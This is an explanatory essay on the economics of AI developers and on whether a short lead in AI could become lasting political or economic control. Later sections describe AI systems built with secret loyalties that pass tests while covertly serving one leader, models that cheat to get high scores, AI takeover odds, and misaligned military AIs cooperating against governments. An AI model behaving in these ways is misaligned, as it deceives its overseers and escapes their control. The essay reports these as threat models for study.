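The economics of AI favour large developers, because a developer pays much of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. How many developers the market can support depends on whether sales grow faster than the cost of staying near the frontier. In 2026 sales seem to have grown faster, so there is room for several developers for now, though the best known of them rely on money and hardware from the same few technology companies.

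### Fixed costs and scale

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. Training the general model is a very large one-off cost. Adapting it to a particular use, such as reading medical records, is a smaller one-off cost. Running it for customers costs a little each time. If $F$ is the one-off cost, $c$ the cost of each use and $q$ the number of uses, the average cost per use is

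$$\frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on equally good models that cost 10 cents per task to run.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sold | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Development cost per task | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Running cost per task | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Average cost per task | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| Profit at a price of $0.50 | $30 billion | −$6 billion |

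A large developer can make a profit at a price that would lose a small developer money, and it can spend that profit on a better model. The same model can also write software, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a developer can spread the cost of building it over many industries.

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before listing its shares, are consistent with this. The half-year figures come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

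| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 1.16 | 16.3 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | 2.33 | 8.95 | about 5 |
| Compute as a share of revenue (%) | 201 | 55 | about 30 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its compute bill grew nearly fourfold. Some of the improvement may be temporary, because the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

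Anthropic's headline net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to the cost of AI, because about $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose because the company had become more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

### How many developers can the market support?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. On the cost formula above, AI would always be one, since two developers pay for two models. But several firms can survive in such a market if sales are large enough. Let $M$ be the amount that all customers together pay each year above the cost of running the models, and $F$ the amount each developer has to spend each year to stay near the frontier. If the developers share $M$ equally, the number that can cover their costs is

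$$n \leq \frac{M}{F}$$

Korinek and Vipra argue that market concentration depends on which of these two amounts grows faster. Rising development costs push the market towards a natural monopoly, while rising demand pushes it away from one. In this invented example, $M$ starts at $60 billion, while $F$ starts at $10 billion and triples every year.

| Developers that can cover their costs | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
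|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ doubles every year | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $M$ quadruples every year | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the largest training runs roughly tripled each year (growing 3.09-fold) over about 15 years. Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million to train in 2023, so at the same growth rate a leading model would cost almost $4 billion in 2026 and about $350 billion in 2030. They mention that simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but that would require faster growth than the estimate they cite.

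The cost of the final training run is also only part of $F$. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that most of that money went to experiments rather than to the models it released.

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than threefold a year, which favours the scenario where profits rise faster and there are more developers. But its revenue started from a low base and can't keep growing 14-fold a year for long.

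$M$ also depends on how hard the developers compete. If customers regard two models as identical, the developers will undercut each other until the price barely covers the running cost. $M$ is then close to zero, and neither developer can recover what it spent on development. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to this in 2024. Several developers can therefore last only if their models differ enough, in quality or in strengths, for customers to pay more than the running cost.

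### Learning from users, switching and vertical integration

Social networks and search engines also began with many competitors and ended with a few, and Korinek and Vipra ask whether the same will happen in AI. One cause of this concentration is much weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful to people when their friends join, but ChatGPT users gain little from other people using it.

A popular developer gets more conversations to train on, which could improve its model and attract more users. But Korinek and Vipra don't think such data are the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that extra data can help a lagging firm more than the leader. If a model improves much less from its tenth million conversations than from its first million, the firm with fewer users gains more from each new one.

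Customers' reluctance to switch is probably a bigger barrier. A person who pays a monthly subscription for one assistant has little reason to pay for a second, and many people stay with what they know. Businesses that pay by use can switch more easily, particularly if developers offer the same software interface.

Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, can either spread power or concentrate it. Google designs its own AI chips, so it avoids paying some of Nvidia's profit margin and can pass some of the saving on to customers. But a company that sells a model and also competes with its customers can refuse to supply them. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which made a programming tool.

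Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that a model supplier may also be able to learn from its customers' usage which products are succeeding, and then build its own versions. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) think control of this infrastructure will determine whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build the applications.

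Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then the only company allowed to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, could use that position to do OpenAI serious harm. That hasn't happened, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in January 2025. OpenAI now rents from several of Microsoft's competitors. A large developer seems to have enough bargaining power to get out of such an arrangement, but a small one may not.

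### Who earns the revenue

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received the largest share of companies' spending on language models, at 40 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 27 per cent and Google with 21 per cent. Those shares give an HHI of about 2,800, roughly as concentrated as a market with 3.5 equal-sized suppliers.

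For 2026 the comparison depends on which figure for OpenAI is right. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion a year. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts:

- According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), an unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.
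- Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, had already put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September.

Anthropic has about 58 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue on the lower figure and about 49 per cent on the higher one. Both sources may have had reasons to make OpenAI look strong to investors. It seems clear that OpenAI has lost the dominance it had in 2023 and that the two companies are now fairly close in revenue.

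### Capital spending and circular investment

Most of the investment comes from companies that own data centres. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, four times as much as when GPT-4 came out in 2023. On that trend, they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, put 2026 spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone at about $700 billion.

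The hyperscalers' planned spending is about six times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, whichever of the two figures for OpenAI's revenue is used. This ratio makes the spending look harder to recover than it is, because the hyperscalers also use their data centres for advertising and ordinary cloud services, and the buildings last for many years. But investors still have good reason to ask where the return will come from.

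Some of the money also circulates between cloud companies and AI developers. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends it renting that company's servers. The cloud company gets its money back as revenue and still has the shares. If other investors later value the developer more highly, the cloud company can also record a profit on its shares. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded similar gains of about $28.7 billion.

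Chip makers also invest in AI developers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven make chips, sell computing power or both. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, warned that such arrangements make it hard to tell whether demand is real or comes from companies financing one another (Asianet Newsable).

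Circular investment can't explain most of Anthropic's current business, because its customers paid it almost twice as much in the first half of 2026 as it spent on compute. Its future commitments are riskier. The New York Times added up agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional, according to The Indian Express. The full amount would average about $80 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue and compares with the roughly $20 billion a year it now spends on compute.

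Cloud companies' investments in AI developers have had a mixed effect on concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not have competed with Google without this money, so the deals increased the number of frontier developers. But they also gave the cloud companies a share in the success of almost any developer that might have displaced them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic while also selling it computing power and reselling Claude.

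### Signs of competition

AI prices have fallen very quickly. Korinek and Vipra calculate that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent within 20 months of releasing GPT-4, while improving the model. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has since cut the prices of its cheaper models again and told investors that it might cut them further.

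Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall. Profit margins are a better test. In 2024 many observers thought leading developers were barely covering their running costs. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute, including training, was about 30 per cent of its revenue, so its prices must be well above the cost of running Claude. Competition has probably become less intense, at least for the best models, although a developer needs some margin to pay for its next model.

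Open-weight models limit those margins. They usually catch up with the leading models within months, and any cloud company with enough chips can then offer the same capability without paying for its development. A leading developer therefore has only a short time to charge a high price for each advance. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not spread power much: the best closed models may stay ahead, and a company may need a lot of capital to profit from a free model.

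Many large companies also use several suppliers. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent said their companies used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. But the firm found that switching becomes harder once a company has built automated work around one model. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, which could be because they are locked in or because they like the product.

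New developers can still enter the market if they have the money. xAI had one of the three best-rated models within 17 months of its founding. Chinese developers have entered with much less compute, helped partly by state support. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the government supplied about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI in China in 2025.

European developers are entering the market on a much smaller scale. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025, whereas Anthropic raised about $107 billion from its listing and private sale. Chatham House thinks some governments and companies will still pay more for a less advanced system if it protects them from a foreign supplier. Those sales could keep a developer such as Mistral in business without making its systems as advanced as the leading ones.

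### Would a bust spread power?

Investors have become more nervous about AI. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell by 6.4 per cent on 5 November 2026, and that American share indices were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. Some critics of the largest companies hope a crash would weaken them.

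In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US communications regulator, warns instead that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The history supports him. Kshirsagar notes that American railways consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the track. Electricity companies in the 1930s and telephone companies after 2000 also consolidated.

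However, the owners of this infrastructure could not keep most of the benefits. Farmers gained from cheaper transport, and internet companies grew by using fibre-optic cables that other firms had laid before going bankrupt. Power spread more widely among users even as it became more concentrated among owners. Chatham House thinks something similar could happen in AI. Customers might turn to cheap open-weight models, and newcomers could buy unused computing power and hire engineers who had lost their jobs. But it accepts that established companies could buy up these resources instead.

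Which of these happens depends partly on how long chips stay useful. Railway track lasts for decades, but Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a newcomer would take over equipment that was already out of date. That may be too pessimistic. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in 2026, two years after it opened, which it would hardly have done if the chips had been nearly worthless. Old chips are poorly suited to training a frontier model, but a hospital or a start-up could still use them to run an open-weight model.

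Whether the economics of AI favour a few developers also depends on who has cash when prices fall. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profits from other businesses, although West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that large technology companies will spend almost $3 trillion up to 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion before it listed. Smaller developers and companies that borrowed to buy chips would probably run out of money first. Anthropic's record share sale in a falling market suggests that nervous investors still invest in the strongest firms.

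A bust would reduce both $M$, the margin available to all developers, and $F$, the cost of keeping up. If the leaders stopped building ever larger models, $F$ might fall by more than $M$, and the market could support more developers. If customers and lenders disappeared faster than the leaders cut their spending, the market would support fewer. A bust would affect Chinese developers too. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites a Reuters report that an index of Chinese technology shares lost 40 per cent in less than four months.

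Wheeler's prediction therefore seems more likely for data centres and frontier developers, which need a lot of cash to survive. Chatham House's is more plausible for companies that use AI, because they can keep running open-weight models they have downloaded even if the developers go bankrupt. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told Hendrix (2026) that lawmakers should prepare their response now instead of improvising in a crisis.

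### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have done more to study the links between AI companies than to break them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud suppliers and for other companies to get computing power and skilled staff. Sharma calls the report a playbook for bringing cases, but it did not require the companies to change anything.

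Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That month, the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

Authorities have been more willing to act when a company uses an existing monopoly to promote its AI products. In September 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, its AI assistant. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to break it up. In December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta's policy of keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp was illegal, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta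 to suspend the policy. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to issue a similar order. The FTC has also been looking into Microsoft's AI and cloud businesses, according to press reports that Sharma cites.

Large companies can avoid a normal merger review by hiring a competitor's staff and licensing its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with the developer Inflection in 2024 for $650 million, and Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion. Korinek and Vipra recommend giving regulators stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a rival's secrets before a court undoes the deal. Such powers would matter most in a bust, because American and EU merger rules can allow an otherwise harmful takeover on the grounds that the target would go bankrupt anyway.

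## Could a short lead in AI become lasting control?

The leading AI developers are only a few months ahead of their followers, which today gives them a limited advantage. Some researchers think a lead of the same length could become decisive once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so capabilities improve much faster than they do now.
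2. A lead of a few months then becomes a much larger gap in capability.
3. The leader turns that gap into economic, military or political control.

Even then, control lasts only if others can't undo it. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as an outcome in which a small group has severely disempowered most people and its position has become "structurally entrenched".

### How a four-month lead could grow

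If capability doubles every $T$ months, a developer with a lead of $L$ months is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

| Time in which capability doubles | Advantage from a four-month lead | Advantage from a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 times |

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies this reasoning to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks that if one of them is still a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research, there is a good chance it will soon have vastly more powerful systems than its competitors.

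A 16-fold lead does not mean 16 times as much power. Suppose capability here means effective compute and, as in the earlier example of a small and a large developer, every tenfold increase adds 10 points of performance. A twofold lead is then worth 3 points and a 16-fold lead 12. The extra 9 points might only make a chatbot slightly better, or they might enable an AI system to break into almost any computer network.

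The gap may also be temporary. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for six months, then stops growing because the company has run out of chips for experiments. A follower starts the same six months of growth four months later. The leader is 16 times ahead from the fourth month to the sixth, but only 4 times ahead in the eighth, and the follower catches up in the tenth. To gain lasting control, the leader would have to act within those few months or find a way to stop the follower from catching up.

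### Does AI research speed itself up?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Both work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows roughly 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better algorithms make that compute about three times as effective. Improvements made after the main training perhaps triple the effect again.

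At those rates, AI could quickly go from a minor contributor to research to the main one. Suppose AI systems do 1 unit of research for every 100 that people do. If human research grows by 5 per cent a year and AI research grows 25-fold a year, the total rises from 101 units to 130 after one year and 735 after two.

But these units aren't interchangeable. If no AI system can do a particular task, running 25 times as many of them won't get it done. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics.

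AI research itself is also likely to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly this happens. Suppose AI systems do all the research and that doubling their capability doubles the amount of research they do. If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones take:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling (months) | Third (months) | Fourth (months) |
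|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Twice as much | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 times as much | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |

In the top row, an endless series of doublings would take only 16 months in total. That can't happen, so a shortage of chips, electricity or data would eventually have to end the acceleration. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all of its own research.

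A shortage of chips could limit progress early, because researchers need them to test their ideas. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025 with data from four AI developers. In one version of their analysis, extra research labour could largely make up for a lack of computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, it could not. Whether chips are a limit therefore depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave.

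Developers report that AI does a considerable share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

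An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

Even if Anthropic's figure is right, the effect on the speed of research could be small. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Most of the speed-up would therefore come late, when people had little left to do.

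For the same reason, the lack of clear acceleration so far is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, and not much faster in the second year. METR, which tests AI systems, has since reported that AI progress doubled, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Either a stronger feedback loop or higher spending on chips could explain a faster pace.

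Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects the automation of AI research to bring much faster progress within a year or two. He helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and was head of safety at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, so his forecast deserves some weight. But while the evidence shows that AI helps with AI research, it does not yet show that it helps enough to keep progress accelerating.

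### Theft, imitation and secrecy

By the same formula, a follower that catches up by a few months can greatly reduce the lead. If capability doubles every month and a follower cuts its lag from four months to one, the leader's advantage falls from 16-fold to twofold. The quickest way to do this would be to steal the leader's model, and Christiano thinks developers' security is too weak to prevent that. He worries that if a developer built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it.

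A thief would still need chips to run the model and to continue the research. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese developer with a stolen American model could run fewer copies and experiments than its owner. Theft would therefore remove much of the lead in knowledge but leave the lead in hardware.

A leader could more easily stop imitation, by keeping its best model for internal use. Cotra thinks a company that did this might use its AI workforce to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. But leading developers now pay for chips partly with money from customers, so a company that stopped selling its best models would need very patient investors or government support.

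Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a much less dramatic scenario among the possible outcomes of creating AI with general human abilities. In this scenario, progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects come slowly and governments cope. This would be close to what has happened with AI so far.

### From capability to wealth and weapons

If a company did keep a large lead, it could try to outgrow everyone else. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how a firm with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the world for long enough to own nearly everything. Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of world output and doubles its output every year, while output elsewhere grows by 3 per cent a year. The company would produce half of world output after about seven years and 99 per cent after about 14.

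This would require the company to keep its monopoly for over a decade, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of a few months. The company would also need land, electricity, minerals and factories, most of which belong to other people and are subject to other governments' laws. Those owners could take a share of the company's gains by charging more as its needs grew. Hadshar acknowledges many such complications, but thinks a well-coordinated group with exclusive access to the most powerful technology might overcome them.

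The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that economic change could happen so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in medicine or transport can kill people. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. On this view, a developer with a much better model than its rivals could still wait decades for the economic gains.

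Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar point from experience with energy and environmental policy. It claims no special knowledge of AI, but reports that technologies have often spread more slowly in practice than spreadsheets projected.

The history supports this reply for hospitals, factories and government offices. The reply is less convincing for AI research, where developers can start using a new model on the day they finish it, and for cyberattacks, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything. A short lead is therefore more likely to matter in these two areas than in the economy as a whole.

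Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to develop superintelligence could defeat all its rivals. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Believers expect it to produce new weapons, vast swarms of drones and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's forces. Some think it would even overcome nuclear deterrence by stopping an enemy from launching its missiles or by producing thousands of interceptors for each missile.

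An attack on a nuclear-armed state would have to work almost perfectly. A strike that destroyed 99 per cent of China's 620 warheads would leave six. Even if defences stopped half of those, three would reach their targets. The attacker would also have to trust a system it had never tested against a real enemy.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI was unlikely to give any state that much confidence. Submarines are very hard to find, and states can counter better sensors with decoys and more missiles. New defences also take years to build, and a rival that saw them being built might attack first or sabotage the leader's data centres. Deterrence seems likely to survive a lead of a few months, though perhaps not one of several years.

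However, deterrence protects only the few states that have nuclear weapons. It does little against cyberattacks or economic pressure that fall short of war, and it doesn't protect citizens from their own government.

### Whom would a ruler still need?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove one of the oldest limits on political power. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to remove the legislators, who voted within hours to end martial law.

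Robots and AI systems trained to obey one person would not refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- Open loyalty: a head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly put his orders first.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company builds systems that pass every test but covertly serve him, including after the government or army has bought them. These systems could then pass the same loyalty on to the next models they help to design.
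- Exclusive access: a few people keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development to themselves.

A ruler could use AI that is openly loyal to him to take control of his country even if every other state had equally good models, because the AI only needs to be able to do the work of his own soldiers and police. This would be most dangerous in countries where leaders have already weakened the courts and legislature.

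Other writers think ordinary people could lose power without a coup. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, points out that states have depended on their people for taxes as well as soldiers. If a government could instead raise its revenue from data centres, it would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. Ball works for OpenAI but was giving his own views.

Oil offers a partial test of this idea, since some governments already live on oil income, which takes few workers to produce. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Ball's argument may therefore apply more to countries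 whose institutions are already weak.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from government to the economy and culture. Companies and states that replace people with AI would outcompete those that don't, so people would lose influence even if nobody planned it. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies would be using their growing wealth to influence politics too. In this account, power could end up with AI systems and institutions that nobody controls, rather than with a small group of people.

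A coup by machines faces practical obstacles. Armies would need large numbers of robots that could replace soldiers on the street, and making these takes longer than copying software. Governments can also test AI systems before using them and buy from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties built in by one company don't affect every system. Davidson and colleagues recommend both measures but worry that military competition could lead governments to skip them.

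A would-be ruler also needs AI that reliably does what he wants. Christiano says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Unless developers solve this problem, a leader who replaced his generals with AI might lose control of it. Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast as they can.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

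*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus for Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave a 40 per cent chance to both conditions being met would put the probability of this outcome at about 9 per cent.

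Most of that probability comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely are that an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, and that the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. According to nonplus, these are less likely mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

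That assumption fits the evidence on how much damage a state can do to a company. It also explains why an alliance between them would be so dangerous, since the government would no longer be an obstacle to the company. The courts would still be an obstacle, as they were when the Defense Department tried to exclude Anthropic. Even without an alliance, a government might not notice the danger in time if the company kept its best models secret, or might depend on them too much to act.

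The other large route, through an autocracy, looks difficult now because China has much less compute than the United States. But the estimate covers a century, and we can't tell much from the current balance about who will have more compute in 2060.

The figures are mostly personal judgement, and their ranges are wide. They combine the author's overall guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Small changes to the inputs of such a model can greatly change the result. If a route needs five separate things to happen, each with a probability of 60 per cent, the probability of all five is about 8 per cent. Raising each guess to 70 per cent roughly doubles that, to 17 per cent. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the numbers, because it depends on reasons that readers can check.

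Many of these arguments also come from a small group of researchers at or close to Forethought, so their agreement is not strong independent confirmation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much wider group of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Power centralisation ranked fourth in expected severity over the next five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. It ranked below dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks.

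In a scenario with practical safeguards, the experts still gave power centralisation more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Only four other risks were above that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Competition between developers or states fell below it, so the experts seem to have thought competition easier to manage than the concentration of power.

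However, the study counted very different events as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion and authoritarian "lock-in". An expert could therefore give power centralisation a high rating without believing that 25 people might control the future. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies. The study shows that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought, but it doesn't test whether a short lead could become permanent.

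### The risks of spreading AI widely

If a large lead is dangerous, an obvious response is to give many people access to equally capable AI. But this also gives more people the chance to misuse it. If each of $n$ independent actors has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.5 per cent with five actors and about 63 per cent with 1,000. This calculation leaves out what the other actors can do to prevent an attack or limit the damage, and much of the dispute is about how effective they would be.

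Naam (2026), a computer scientist and investor, considers concentrated power the greatest danger from AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, he argues that wide access lets organisations find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and that people could use different developers' models to check one another. He thinks these defences would be effective enough, but would reconsider if he came to believe that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

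Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI to a few companies. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to those companies' failures.

The case for openness is stronger for software than for biological weapons. A defender can repair a software flaw before an attacker uses it, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in a day. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios, concludes that open-weight models prevent the concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. A government that waits until a dangerous model is public before building those defences will be too late, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

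Competition among developers also creates risks. Cotra warns that keeping several companies at the same level gives each less time to make its systems safe. Rival systems also might not restrain one another. If developers train them in similar ways and they all end up with goals that people did not intend, American and Chinese military AI might even cooperate against both governments.

Cotra therefore prefers two other measures, with an independent body to check that companies comply. One is to make AI companies sell access to any model they use internally. This would reduce the advantage of secrecy without publishing the model's parameters, and the company could still cut off a customer who misused the model. But the requirement would conflict with the current practice of offering the most dangerous models only to selected organisations.

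The other is to make companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company or its chief executive. That would make it harder for a company's leader to seize power through AI, but it would do much less to stop a ruler who can change the law.
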